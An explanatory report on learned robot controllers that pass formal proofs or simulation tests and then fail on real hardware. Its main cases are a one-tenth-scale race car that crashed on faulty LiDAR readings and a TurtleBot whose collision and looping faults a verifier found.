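# When Learned Controllers Verified in Simulation Fail on Real Robots

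## What it means to verify a learned controller in simulation

A learned controller is a program that designers train, rather than write rule by rule, to steer a machine such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. The program is usually a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It takes in sensor readings and outputs commands, such as a steering angle or the thrust of each rotor. Roboticists also call the controller a policy, and they call the machine the plant.

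Much of the training happens in a simulator, because a simulated drone can crash a million times at almost no cost. Engineers then want some assurance that the network is safe before it controls a real machine, and they usually look for that in simulation too. Sometimes they prove that the network keeps a mathematical model of the machine out of unsafe states. More often they run the simulator many times and count the accidents. Both methods provide evidence about the model, and the real machine differs from it in ways that may or may not matter. For example, laser beams bounce off shiny surfaces, motors take time to spin up, and batteries weaken under load. Controllers with good records in simulation have crashed on hardware because of differences as small as these.

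### The closed loop

Take a toy robot that drives straight at a wall. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres and u its speed in metres per second. Ten times a second the robot takes a measurement, computes a new speed and holds that speed until the next measurement. With t counting the steps, the plant equation is

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.1 · u(t)

A laser rangefinder measures the distance, and the simplest sensor model has it return the truth, y(t) = x(t). The controller is a neural network with a single neuron:

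u(t) = max(0, y(t) − 0.5)

The robot drives fast when the wall is far away, slows as it gets closer, and stops half a metre short. Each command changes the robot's position, which changes the next sensor reading and therefore the next command. Verification has to cover this closed loop, because a network whose individual responses all look sensible can still drive a heavy car with slow brakes into a wall.

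Research models have the same kinds of parts, but more of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) models a robot that moves on a flat floor among obstacles. Its plant equation is x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), where x is now a list of numbers that includes the position, and A and B are matrices. The sensor is a LiDAR, a scanner that sends out a fan of laser beams and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each. The network passes those distances through several layers of the same max(0, ·) neurons, called ReLUs.

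Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) model time more carefully in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Their plant moves continuously while the controller runs once per period, and a command computed during one period takes effect at the start of the next. But the plant responds instantly once the command takes effect, which they concede is "not quite realistic", though common in such models.

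### Where the network comes from

In reinforcement learning, the network issues commands in the simulator and receives a numerical reward at each step, such as a few points for every step without a collision and a large deduction for a crash. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour commands that earned more reward. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the controller will do in the long run, but only the controller is deployed on the robot. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) describes how the critic's estimates are used to correct the controller.

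In imitation learning, engineers record which command an expert gives in each situation and train the network to reproduce it. The expert may be a human driver or an optimisation program that computes, say, the fastest path to a target in the model. Clavière and colleagues' test problem uses imitation to replace the tables in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu looks up the best turn in these tables, which take over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. A set of 45 networks approximates them in about 3 megabytes. The networks don't match the tables exactly, and the examples don't specify what the networks should do in situations between the recorded ones.

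Both methods make the network dependent on its simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) that a policy can score very well just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. An optimal path has a related weakness, since it is optimal for the model and often runs the modelled machine close to its limits.

### Proving a property of the model

To verify that a controller is safe, one must first state "safe" as a property that can be proved. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) give the general form as a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states, and the requirement that no run from the first ever enters the second. Engineers often add a time limit. The main case with a proof of the full closed loop is a one-tenth-scale race car, studied by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) in *Case Study*. They set out to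 show that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of either wall during 7 seconds of driving, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of a hallway. A matching property for the toy robot would be that, from any starting distance between 2 and 3 metres, the distance never falls below 0.3 metres for 5 seconds.

One way to prove it is to compute the reachable set, which is every state the modelled system can enter from the given starting states in the given time. For the toy robot this takes a line of arithmetic, because each step shrinks x − 0.5 by a tenth. Starting distances of 2 to 3 metres become 1.85 to 2.75 metres after one step and roughly 1.72 to 2.53 after two. After fifty steps they all lie between 0.50 and 0.52. The robot never backs up, so within each step its distance is smallest at the end, and none of these end distances is below 0.5. The property therefore holds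 for all of the infinitely many starting distances in the range.

For a real network, computing the exact set of states the system can reach is infeasible, so tools enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain it. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the modelled system can't reach one. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because either the system can reach them or the enclosure is too loose. The looseness compounds from step to step, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it was a persistent problem for the early tools, which relied on boxes. Later tools approximate the network's curve with polynomials, which makes the enclosure tighter. One can also compute backwards from the unsafe states to find all the states that could lead to them.

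Other proofs use a solver to search for a counterexample, an input or run that violates the property. If an exhaustive search finds none, the model contains no violation. Sun and colleagues divide their robot's world into regions and use a solver to check, for each pair of regions, whether the robot could get from the first to the second in one step. One part of the solver chooses which ReLUs to treat as active, which turns the network into a linear formula. Another part checks that choice against the weights, the plant equation and the LiDAR geometry. If the choice fails, this part returns a short reason, which lets the solver skip every other choice with the same flaw. After deleting the impossible steps, the method works backwards from the obstacles and marks each region from which the robot might hit one. The robot can start safely from any unmarked region.

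A proof can cover runs of any length. Dawson and colleagues describe barrier certificates, which are functions of the state that are zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and unable to go from zero or below to positive during a run. For the toy robot, 0.5 − x is such a function. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a logic for moving systems to prove that a highway car would not collide on a trip of any length, in a single lane with cars ahead or behind. They also found that the task's written specification was inconsistent with the simulator that came with it.

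### Testing in simulation

A simulation test covers a finite number of runs. In one kind of testing, called falsification, researchers use those runs to search for failures. Clavière and colleagues point out that falsification can show that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe.

Random runs support a weaker, statistical conclusion. Curcio and colleagues accept a controller once they can say, with 99% confidence, that it violates its requirements in at most 1% of scenarios. This takes about 459 independent runs without a violation, because a controller with a true violation rate of 1% would complete 459 runs without a violation less than 1% of the time (0.99 to the power 459 is about 0.0099). Passing is evidence that violations are rare, and the test places few demands on the network or the simulator. But a controller that crashes on average once in 200 runs still has about a one-in-ten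 chance of passing. The percentages also apply only to scenarios drawn from the simulator's distribution of starting states and disturbances.

The terminology is loose. Curcio and colleagues call networks that pass their test "formally verified". In this report, that term applies only to controllers with a proof covering every behaviour of a model. A controller that had no failures in a sample of runs is "simulation-tested", and "simulation-verified" covers both.

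### What a proof takes for granted

A closed-loop proof has premises, and the toy robot needs all the usual ones:

- the plant equation, which here leaves out inertia and wheel slip;
- the parameters in it, such as the exact 0.1 (on real machines, masses, friction and motor constants, which are hard to measure and drift with wear);
- the sensor model, y = x;
- the timing, with a fresh command every tenth of a second and no delay;
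- the starting states, and the wall standing where the model has it;
- the network as a mathematical function, with fixed weights and usually exact arithmetic, where the robot runs rounded numbers on a chip.

Suppose the robot has almost stopped, 0.51 metres from the wall, when a laser pulse glances off a shiny panel and the rangefinder returns its maximum reading of 5 metres. The controller commands 4.5 metres per second, and a tenth of a second later the robot is 6 centimetres from the wall. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the rangefinder reading equals the true distance (y = x), which was false for one step. Its guarantee is model-relative, meaning that it applies to the real robot only if the model covers what the robot does. How much evidence such a proof provides about the real robot is a harder question, to be addressed after the cases.

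### When the machine behaves differently

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in a model or simulator and its behaviour on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the mismatch between simulation and reality in physics and sensing, from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a particular policy's expected total reward in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, because a tolerant controller may do well on a machine that its simulator models badly. They list many sources of mismatch, including LiDAR reflections, communication delays, motor lag, battery voltage and contact friction.

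A transfer failure is a crash, a property violation or a marked loss of performance that occurs on hardware and that the simulation did not predict. If a verifier finds a fault in the model and the real robot then shows the same fault, that is not a transfer failure, because the simulation predicted it.

Curcio and colleagues saw a controller that was not learned fail to transfer from simulation to a real robot. They tested their networks on a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and compared them with a linear controller that had a mathematical certificate derived from a simplified model. All the controllers did about equally well in the manufacturer's detailed simulator. On the real drone, the linear controller was slower, and it failed when a large fan blew at it, while the networks completed the course. They attribute the failure mainly to the mismatch between the model and the real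 drone.

The standard precaution is domain randomization, which means training on many simulated variants of the plant so that the controller learns to tolerate differences. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They argued that with enough variety, the real world may be, for the network, "just another variation". *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes this visual randomization from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. Controllers mostly need dynamics randomization. For the toy robot, it would mean training with values between 0.08 and 0.12 instead of exactly 0.1.

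Randomization often helps, but it still covers only a sample of conditions, and it varies only what the simulator contains. Ranges that are too wide can also make the task unsolvable and the controller worse. Curcio and colleagues trained four reinforcement-learning controllers with randomization to balance a pole on a cart. All four failed the statistical test, and even in the smaller of two operating regions they broke the safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of simulated scenarios.

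### How the cases were chosen

A case qualified if a learned controller had some evidence from a model, either a proof or a test, before it ran on a physical machine, and if someone published enough detail to compare the model with the physical run. These cases can show how a failure happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often transfer fails. Many controllers transfer well, including networks for walking robots and champion-level drone racing, and many failures probably go unpublished.

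Most of these controllers were tested only in simulation, and published hardware trials of formally verified learned controllers are rare. Manganaris and colleagues find that the methods that compute reachable sets have mostly succeeded only in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Sun and colleagues evaluated theirs in numerical simulation. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied centimetre-scale drones modelled on a gliding seed, and judged that the training methods they tried made the networks more robust but were "limited in scope and usefulness". In the field's annual tool comparison this year, four tools worked on 12 benchmark problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The race car is the main exception. Its proof covers the network, the car and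 the LiDAR together, and the car was then tested in a real hallway.

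## A one-tenth-scale race car: proved safe, then crashed on faulty laser readings

The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale vehicle for an autonomous racing competition. It can reach 40 miles per hour, but Ivanov and colleagues fixed the throttle, which limited the speed to about 2.4 metres per second, and had a neural network control only the steering. The network's only input was LiDAR distances. They trained twelve such controllers in a model of the car and a hallway with a right-angled turn, tried to prove each one safe in that model, and then ran each one twenty times in a real hallway of the same dimensions. They proved ten of the twelve safe in the model. In the real hallway, 59 of the 240 runs ended in a crash, and every controller crashed at least once.

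### The car and its laser in equations

The plant is a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one steered wheel and the two rear wheels as one fixed wheel. Its state consists of the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ, which change at these rates:

dx/dt = v · cos θ

dy/dt = v · sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633 · (0.2 · (u − 4) − v)

dθ/dt = v · tan δ / 0.45

Here u is the throttle, δ is the steering angle, and 0.45 metres is the distance from the front of the bicycle to the rear. The team fitted the three constants in the speed equation to the real car. With the throttle fixed at 16, the acceleration falls to zero when v reaches 0.2 · (16 − 4) = 2.4 metres per second. The steering turns at most 15 degrees either way, so the tightest circle the modelled car can drive has a radius of 0.45 / tan 15°, or about 1.7 metres.

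A complete bicycle model also has a slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because most verification tools can't process the inverse tangent in its formula. They saw no significant loss of accuracy at such low speeds.

The LiDAR model calculates each reading from geometry alone. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, and a ray that meets no obstacle within 5 metres returns 5 metres. In a hallway with straight walls, the reading is d / cos φ, where d is the shortest distance from the car to the wall and φ is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall. Near a turn, a ray can hit any of four walls, so the model compares the ray's direction with the directions of the two corners and uses the matching formula.

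The hallway is 1.5 metres wide, according to *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Suppose the car drives along the middle. The reading from the ray pointing straight at the right-hand wall is 0.75 metres, but a ray only 11.5 degrees to the right of the car's heading meets that wall much further ahead, at about 3.8 metres. If the car turns one degree to the left, the second reading grows to 4.1 metres. A small uncertainty about the heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty about the network's input, which makes the proof much harder.

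### Controllers built for the verifier

The twelve controllers covered two training algorithms and two network sizes, with three training runs for each combination. Both algorithms are reinforcement learning methods suited to continuous commands, such as a steering angle. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains the controller to output the commands that a single critic network scores highest. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) uses two critics, which makes training more stable.

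The reward was 10 − 0.05 · δ² for each step without a crash, where δ is the steering angle in degrees, and −100 for a crash. Steering by 10 degrees therefore halved the reward for that step. The team wanted smooth controllers, partly because they are easier to verify. They dropped the steering penalty in turns, where it could cause training to settle on a poor solution.

Verification also influenced the design of the networks. Each had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons, with every neuron connected to all those in the layer before it. Convolutional networks, which reuse small groups of weights across the input, are easier to train on long scans but hard to verify with existing tools. The controllers also used only 21 of the 1,081 rays, spread between 115 degrees left and 115 degrees right. The outermost rays were unusable because of a hardware problem.

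### How Verisig handles a network

The verification tool, Verisig (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), translates the network into a hybrid system, a model that follows differential equations within each of several modes and can jump from one mode to another. The car is already a hybrid system because its motion is continuous, while the steering command jumps ten times a second and the LiDAR formulas switch as rays pass from wall to wall.

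The translation works because the neurons use smooth S-shaped functions. Each neuron in the race car's networks computes tanh(z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs and tanh rises from −1 to 1. A differential equation can produce the same value. An artificial clock and a variable g both start at 0, and g changes at the rate z · (1 − g²). When the clock reaches 1, g equals tanh(z) exactly. All the neurons in a layer can run side by side, so each layer becomes one mode, and the jump to the next mode applies the next layer's weights. The car's own clock stands still while the layers run.

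The result is one large hybrid system that contains both the network and the car, and an existing program called Flow* can compute its reachable set. Flow* encloses the set in Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to contain the polynomial's error, so the enclosure can curve to follow the set, whereas a box would also include the empty space in its corners.

Verifying the network took roughly 10% of the computing time. Most of it went into the plant, including the laser. Flow* tracks a set of possible car positions, and near the turn the same ray may hit one wall from some positions and a different wall from others. Flow* must then follow each possibility as a separate path, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of rays.

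### What the team proved

The property is that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway must not come within 0.3 metres of either wall for 7 seconds. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to reach top speed, take the turn and get about halfway along the next hallway.

A wide starting range makes the enclosure loose, so the team cut the 20-centimetre range into 40 slices of 0.5 centimetres and verified each separately. If that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 centimetres and then 0.1. They gave up on a controller if verification with 0.1-centimetre slices was still unfinished after ten hours.

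Seven controllers passed with slices of 0.5 centimetres, including all six trained with TD3. Three DDPG controllers needed slices of 0.2 centimetres. The team could not prove the other two DDPG controllers safe, so it is unknown whether they are safe in the model. For one of the larger DDPG networks, 100 slices at an average of 4.7 hours each come to more than 19 days of processor time, though the team's 80-core machine could run many slices at once.

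Verification was mostly infeasible with more rays. With 41 rays, the team verified 98 of 100 slices for one small network and stopped the last two after 24 hours. They did not finish verifying the larger 41-ray network or either of the two 61-ray networks.

### The runs in the real hallway

Before the driving trials, Ivanov and colleagues checked the LiDAR model with the car standing still. The measured distance was within 5 centimetres of the predicted distance for more than 90% of the rays that had not been deflected by a shiny surface, so the model's geometry was sound as long as the laser pulses came back.

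They ran each controller ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified hallway. Each run lasted seven seconds and counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. This standard is weaker than the property they had proved, because a car that passed 10 centimetres from a wall would count as safe even though the proof had ruled out passing that close. The number of crashes is therefore the minimum number of violations.

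| Controller | Slice size in the proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | no proof | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
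| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | no proof | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

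Covering the surfaces in the hallway reduced the number of crashes from 48 in 120 runs to 11 in 120.

These figures come from the published conference paper. In an October 2019 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues reported nine safe runs in the unmodified hallway, instead of five, for the second of the larger TD3 controllers. Waite and colleagues repeat the figure of nine. They also describe all twelve controllers as verified, although the published table marks two as unfinished.

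### Whether the proofs picked out safer controllers

With the reflective surfaces covered, the proved controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two unproved ones in 19 of 20. These counts don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that, when few reflections occur, the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance", because the unproved controllers did slightly better than the proved ones. The runs in the covered hallway do show that the model was good, since most controllers that were safe in the model were also safe in a real hallway that resembled it.

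The results from the unmodified hallway look more favourable to the claim, but they come from few controllers. The proved controllers were safe in 64 of 100 runs and the unproved ones in 8 of 20. Only two controllers lacked a proof, and one of them was safe in eight of its ten runs while the other crashed every time. Each controller's ten runs were not independent tests, because the same network drove past the same shiny surfaces each time, so the sample size for this comparison is closer to the 12 controllers than to the 120 runs.

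Whether a controller counts as proved also depends on how much verification the team had completed with the tool. The 2019 preprint has proofs for only seven of the twelve controllers. In its tables, proved controllers were safe in 47 of 70 runs in the unmodified hallway and unproved ones in 29 of 50, a difference of 9 percentage points instead of 24.

Slice size might be a better guide to safety on the real car than whether a controller was proved safe. Ivanov and colleagues argue that networks needing narrower slices are less robust to changes in their input. They simulated two DDPG controllers that had been hard to verify and found that small changes in the starting position produced drastically different paths. Both also did badly in the real hallway. Across all the proved controllers, those verified with 0.5-centimetre slices were safe in 52 of 70 runs in the unmodified hallway, and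 those that needed 0.2-centimetre slices were safe in 12 of 30.

However, six of the seven controllers with the wider slices were trained with TD3. The TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs in the unmodified hallway and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60, so the training algorithm, rather than the slice size, may explain the difference. The pattern does not hold among the DDPG controllers: the one proved safe with 0.5-centimetre slices was safe in 2 of 10 runs, the three that needed 0.2-centimetre slices in 12 of 30, and the two without a proof in 8 of 20.

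The authors' view could still be right if TD3 tends to produce smoother networks, and if smoother networks are both easier to verify and less affected by one bad reading. An easy proof would then be a sign that the network will also cope better on the real car. These data can't show whether this is true, because every TD3 controller has a proof at the same slice size. The only DDPG controller with an equally easy proof crashed in eight runs out of ten. Twelve controllers are also too few to show that a proof predicts safer driving.

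### A reflected ray reads as open space

The race car's LiDAR failed the same way as the toy robot's rangefinder. Pulses bounced off shiny surfaces, and the scan showed no obstacle in those directions. But the race car's scans had several such gaps at once. In the model, long readings to one side meant the hallway opened into a turn, so a controller that steers towards a false opening is probably doing what earned it rewards in training.

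If the modelled car is in the middle of the hallway at top speed and steers fully towards one wall, it has little time to recover. It comes within 0.3 metres of that wall after about half a second, in which the controller issues five commands.

The evidence for this cause is good. Covering the surfaces prevented most of the crashes, and the car, the controllers and the hallway's dimensions stayed the same. The DDPG controllers improved most, from 22 safe runs in 60 to 54, while the TD3 controllers went from 50 to 55. Ivanov and colleagues also recorded the scans, and they attributed even the crashes in the covered hallway to LiDAR faults they had failed to eliminate.

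The researchers then reproduced the crashes in simulation. They tested four controllers with five randomly chosen laser rays removed around the turn, a pattern they had seen in a scan from a real crash. The first small DDPG controller was safe in 24% of the simulated runs and none of its ten real runs. The second large DDPG controller was safe in 51% of the simulated runs and four of its ten real ones. The two TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83% of the simulated runs, and each was safe in nine of its ten real ones. The simulated percentages match the real results only roughly, but they do separate the controllers that crashed often on the real car from those that rarely did.

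A simulator can therefore reproduce this fault once someone knows to include it. None of the ten proofs included it, so their guarantees don't cover a car whose laser sometimes misses a wall.

Training a controller on faulty scans did not solve the problem. Ivanov and colleagues used the usual precautions for transfer, such as random starting conditions and measurement noise, but neither algorithm produced a network that could cope with missing rays. They point to the size of the error, since ordinary noise shifts a reading by a few centimetres, while a reflection can change it from 0.75 metres to 5. Waite and colleagues add that the error is also abrupt. A surface may reflect a ray away at one angle and return it to the sensor at another, so a slight movement of the car can make a ray vanish or reappear, and networks have trouble learning a rule with such sudden changes. Ivanov and colleagues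 suggested convolutional networks, or recurrent networks, which carry information over from earlier scans and so might still account for a wall that was detected a tenth of a second earlier.

### Missing rays since 2020

Some of the same researchers first extended the proof to longer drives. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of five kinds of track segment, such as a straight or a sharp left turn. They proved that each controller brings the car safely to the end of its segment, in a position from which it can start any other segment, so the car can complete any track made of those segments. Another network predicts the current segment from the LiDAR scan, and the proof allows for wrong predictions. But the case study used a simulation model, so it did not test the controllers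 against real LiDAR reflections.

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, studied the laser faults directly. They trained six new controllers for the same turn and simulated each one 50,000 times with three versions of the laser. The first gave true distances with slight noise. The second was missing five random rays for the whole run. The third was a generative network trained to imitate the scans from the 2020 trials. For each controller, they estimated how much room the car kept beyond the required distance from the walls in all but the worst 10% of runs. All six controllers kept some room to spare with the first laser, but none did with either faulty laser.

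They found "little correlation" between how controllers did with clean readings and how they did with faulty ones. The controller with the most room to spare on clean readings had the worst result on the imitated scans, and the one that came fifth of six on clean readings had the best. If this held for real cars, ranking controllers in a clean simulator would be almost no help in choosing one to trust in a shiny hallway.

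They also compared the steering commands under each simulated laser with the commands the same controllers gave on real scans from the straight part of the hallway. Dropping five random rays barely improved the match over clean simulated readings, and for three of the six controllers it made the match worse. The imitated scans produced a much closer match for all six. So dropping rays seems good enough to expose a fragile controller, but too crude to predict what it will do.

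Waite and colleagues went further and included the faults in a proof. From 115 recorded runs of the original controllers, they estimated where the car was at each moment and marked every ray that disagreed with the geometric model. They then trained a network to predict which rays would fail at a given position and heading, and the new LiDAR model sets those rays to their maximum range. They trained a second network, a denoiser, to clean up faulty scans before they reach the controller.

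With both networks in the loop, they proved that one of the small TD3 controllers takes the turn without crashing from a 20-centimetre range of starting positions. They split that range into 8,236 slices, most of them a fortieth of a millimetre wide. Each slice took an average of three hours to verify, for a total of nearly three years of processor time.

The new proof is only as reliable as its fault model. The version used for the proof got every ray right in 87% of scans, but Waite and colleagues tested it on the scans it was trained on because they had too few runs to set any aside. Without the denoiser, simulated crash rates were close to the real ones for many controllers but far off for some. One DDPG controller was safe in 88% of simulated runs but in only four of its ten real ones. Waite and colleagues left a trial on the real car for future work.

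In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) bound the error in the system's estimate of the car's position and heading instead of modelling individual laser rays. They run the system thousands of times, record the errors, and compute a bound that should hold for 95% of new runs. Verisig then computes the reachable set for any error within the bound. Because the error depends on where the car is, they compute a separate bound for each region of the track. In the race-car case, most of the error occurred near the corner, and the verified car stayed about 21 centimetres from the walls. However, the car and its errors were simulated, and the 95% applies only to new runs that resemble the recorded ones. Using the method in a real hallway would require collecting the errors again, and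 perhaps again after the furnishings change.

A less demanding option is to monitor the car as it drives. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, took a small DDPG controller from the 2020 study and simulated it with three or five laser rays missing. Their monitor predicts the car's path five steps ahead and raises an alarm if the path comes too close to a wall. With five rays missing, a plain path predictor caught 48% of the coming violations. Their monitor did better by widening its safety margin after errors and retraining on the runs it had predicted badly. But they assume that the monitor has an exact map and the car's exact position, and a car with only a faulty laser to locate itself would have neither.

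None of these studies drove the real car again. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* didn't either. Its 2026 experiments raced simulated F1/10 cars with impaired LiDAR against a slower opponent.

*Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same fault in a LiDAR-guided drone, which flew in the real world but couldn't always avoid thin obstacles. In its simulator, every ray returned a distance, but the real sensor produced many invalid readings even when it faced a plain wall. The researchers suspect that this mismatch contributed to the failures.

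Much depends on the value the software records when a laser ray doesn't return. In *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion* (2026), a ray that hits nothing in the simulator gets a special value meaning "unobserved", so the controller can learn to treat a missing reading differently from a long one. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses a riskier method on a wheeled indoor robot with a formally verified safety module. The robot's software first filters out isolated bad readings, then sets any ray that is still missing to the maximum range of 3 metres. The researchers reuse the module on hardware without a new proof, on the condition that its inputs stay within the verified bounds of 0 to 3 metres, but a false reading of 3 metres meets that condition even when a wall is nearby.

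## A wheeled indoor robot: faults found by a verifier and confirmed on the machine

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 networks to drive a TurtleBot 3, a small two-wheeled robot common in research labs. They used a verifier to check whether each network could ever drive into an obstacle it had detected or turn on the spot forever. The verifier found at least one of these faults in 778 networks, and the physical robot showed such faults too. In the race-car study, by contrast, the verifier had shown that the controllers were safe, and the real car crashed for a reason outside the model.

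### The robot and its networks

The robot has to reach a target without a map. Its network takes nine inputs: seven LiDAR distances, the angle to the target and the distance to the target. The seven laser beams are 30 degrees apart, cover the half-circle in front of the robot and reach 1 metre. The network has two layers of 16 ReLU neurons and three outputs, one for each action. The robot can move forward 5 centimetres or turn 30 degrees left or right on the spot.

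The reward at each step was three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001, with 1 point added for reaching the target and 1 deducted for a collision. A thousand wasted steps therefore reduced the total reward by about as much as one collision, so the reward did little to discourage delay.

The team trained 260 networks with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms. Double deep Q-network (DDQN) learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Reinforce adjusts the controller directly to favour actions that were followed by high reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adds a critic and limits how far the controller can change in one update.

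Amir and colleagues kept only networks with a success rate of at least 96% in training, so all 780 had performed well in simulation. The networks are not all independent, because each algorithm ran from 52 random seeds and each seed supplied five networks that differed only in how long they had trained.

### One query, worked through

The verifier, a program called Marabou, takes a network and two conditions. The precondition P describes the inputs of interest, and Q is the negation of the property the engineers want. Marabou searches for an input that satisfies P and makes the network's output satisfy Q.

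Call the seven distances l1 to l7 from left to right, so that l4 is the beam pointing straight ahead, and let d be the distance to the target. The query for a forward collision is roughly this:

P: l4 is between 0.135 and 0.185 metres, the other six distances are at least 0.2 metres, and d is large enough that the robot has not arrived

Q: the network chooses "forward"

P describes inputs where an obstacle is so close that one step forward will hit it, and the robot has room to turn away. The network should not choose "forward" in this situation, so Q is the condition that it does. If Marabou finds an input that meets both conditions, it returns SAT (satisfiable) and the input, which is a counterexample. If no such input exists, it returns UNSAT, which means the network never chooses "forward" for any input that P allows.

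Suppose a simple network always scored "forward" as l4 + 0.5 · d and each turn as 0.6, with d at most 1. With an obstacle at 0.18 metres and a target 1 metre away, "forward" would score 0.68, which beats 0.6, so the result is SAT. If the coefficient were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the forward score could not exceed 0.185 + 0.4 = 0.585, and the result would be UNSAT. The real networks have 32 ReLUs, and so about 4 billion combinations of active and inactive neurons, but a collision query usually took only seconds.

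The queries for left and right collisions put the obstacle on the beam 30 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead. The robot is wide enough to hit it by going forward.

### Queries about loops

A loop takes several steps, so its query contains several copies of the network, one for each step. The alternating loop, in which the robot turns one way and then back, needs only two. After the second turn, the robot faces its original direction and gets its original readings. Since the network is deterministic, the robot will keep repeating the same two turns.

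The second copy's readings have to describe the same room as the first copy's. Amir and colleagues met this requirement by making the beam spacing equal to the turning angle. After a 30-degree turn to the right, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so six of the seven readings carry over and only the rightmost is new.

The other two loop queries check whether the robot can keep turning left, or keep turning right, through a full circle. Each needs twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total, and usually takes a few hours to compute. About 450 of the 1,560 full-circle queries had not finished at the 12-hour limit. All the loop queries excluded scenes in which obstacles blocked the robot on every side, so any loop they found was a fault of the network.

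### What the verifier found

| Training algorithm | Networks with at least one collision fault | Networks with an alternating loop | Full-circle queries with a fault (finished queries only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

Only 28 networks passed all three collision queries, and 26 of those failed a loop query. The remaining two were trained with PPO. One needed twice as much free space ahead as the other before moving forward, which could stop it from reaching a target close to an obstacle.

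SAT means only that at least one bad input exists, so these numbers do not mean that nearly all the robots crashed often. In fact, 752 networks had a bad collision input while still succeeding in at least 96% of training runs. Some of those inputs may be scenes that a robot would seldom meet. The queries don't measure how often a network would fail, so we can't use them to distinguish networks that fail rarely from those that fail often.

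Verifiers find faults that a search that takes less computation misses. Amir and colleagues also tried a gradient-based attack, a form of falsification that changes the input in small steps that bring the network closer to a violation. It found 1,421 collision faults, while the verifier Marabou found 2,126. Longer training did not reliably remove faults. With DDQN, the team counted 21 cases in which a network avoided full-circle loops but a longer-trained network from the same seed did not. There were 10 such cases with Reinforce and one with PPO.

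### On the physical robot

Amir and colleagues then used a real TurtleBot 3 to run networks that the verifier had flagged. They report that these networks showed the unwanted behaviour, and they published a short video of it. They give no other hardware evidence. They do not say how many networks, scenes or runs the tests included, and they report no comparison with the two networks that passed.

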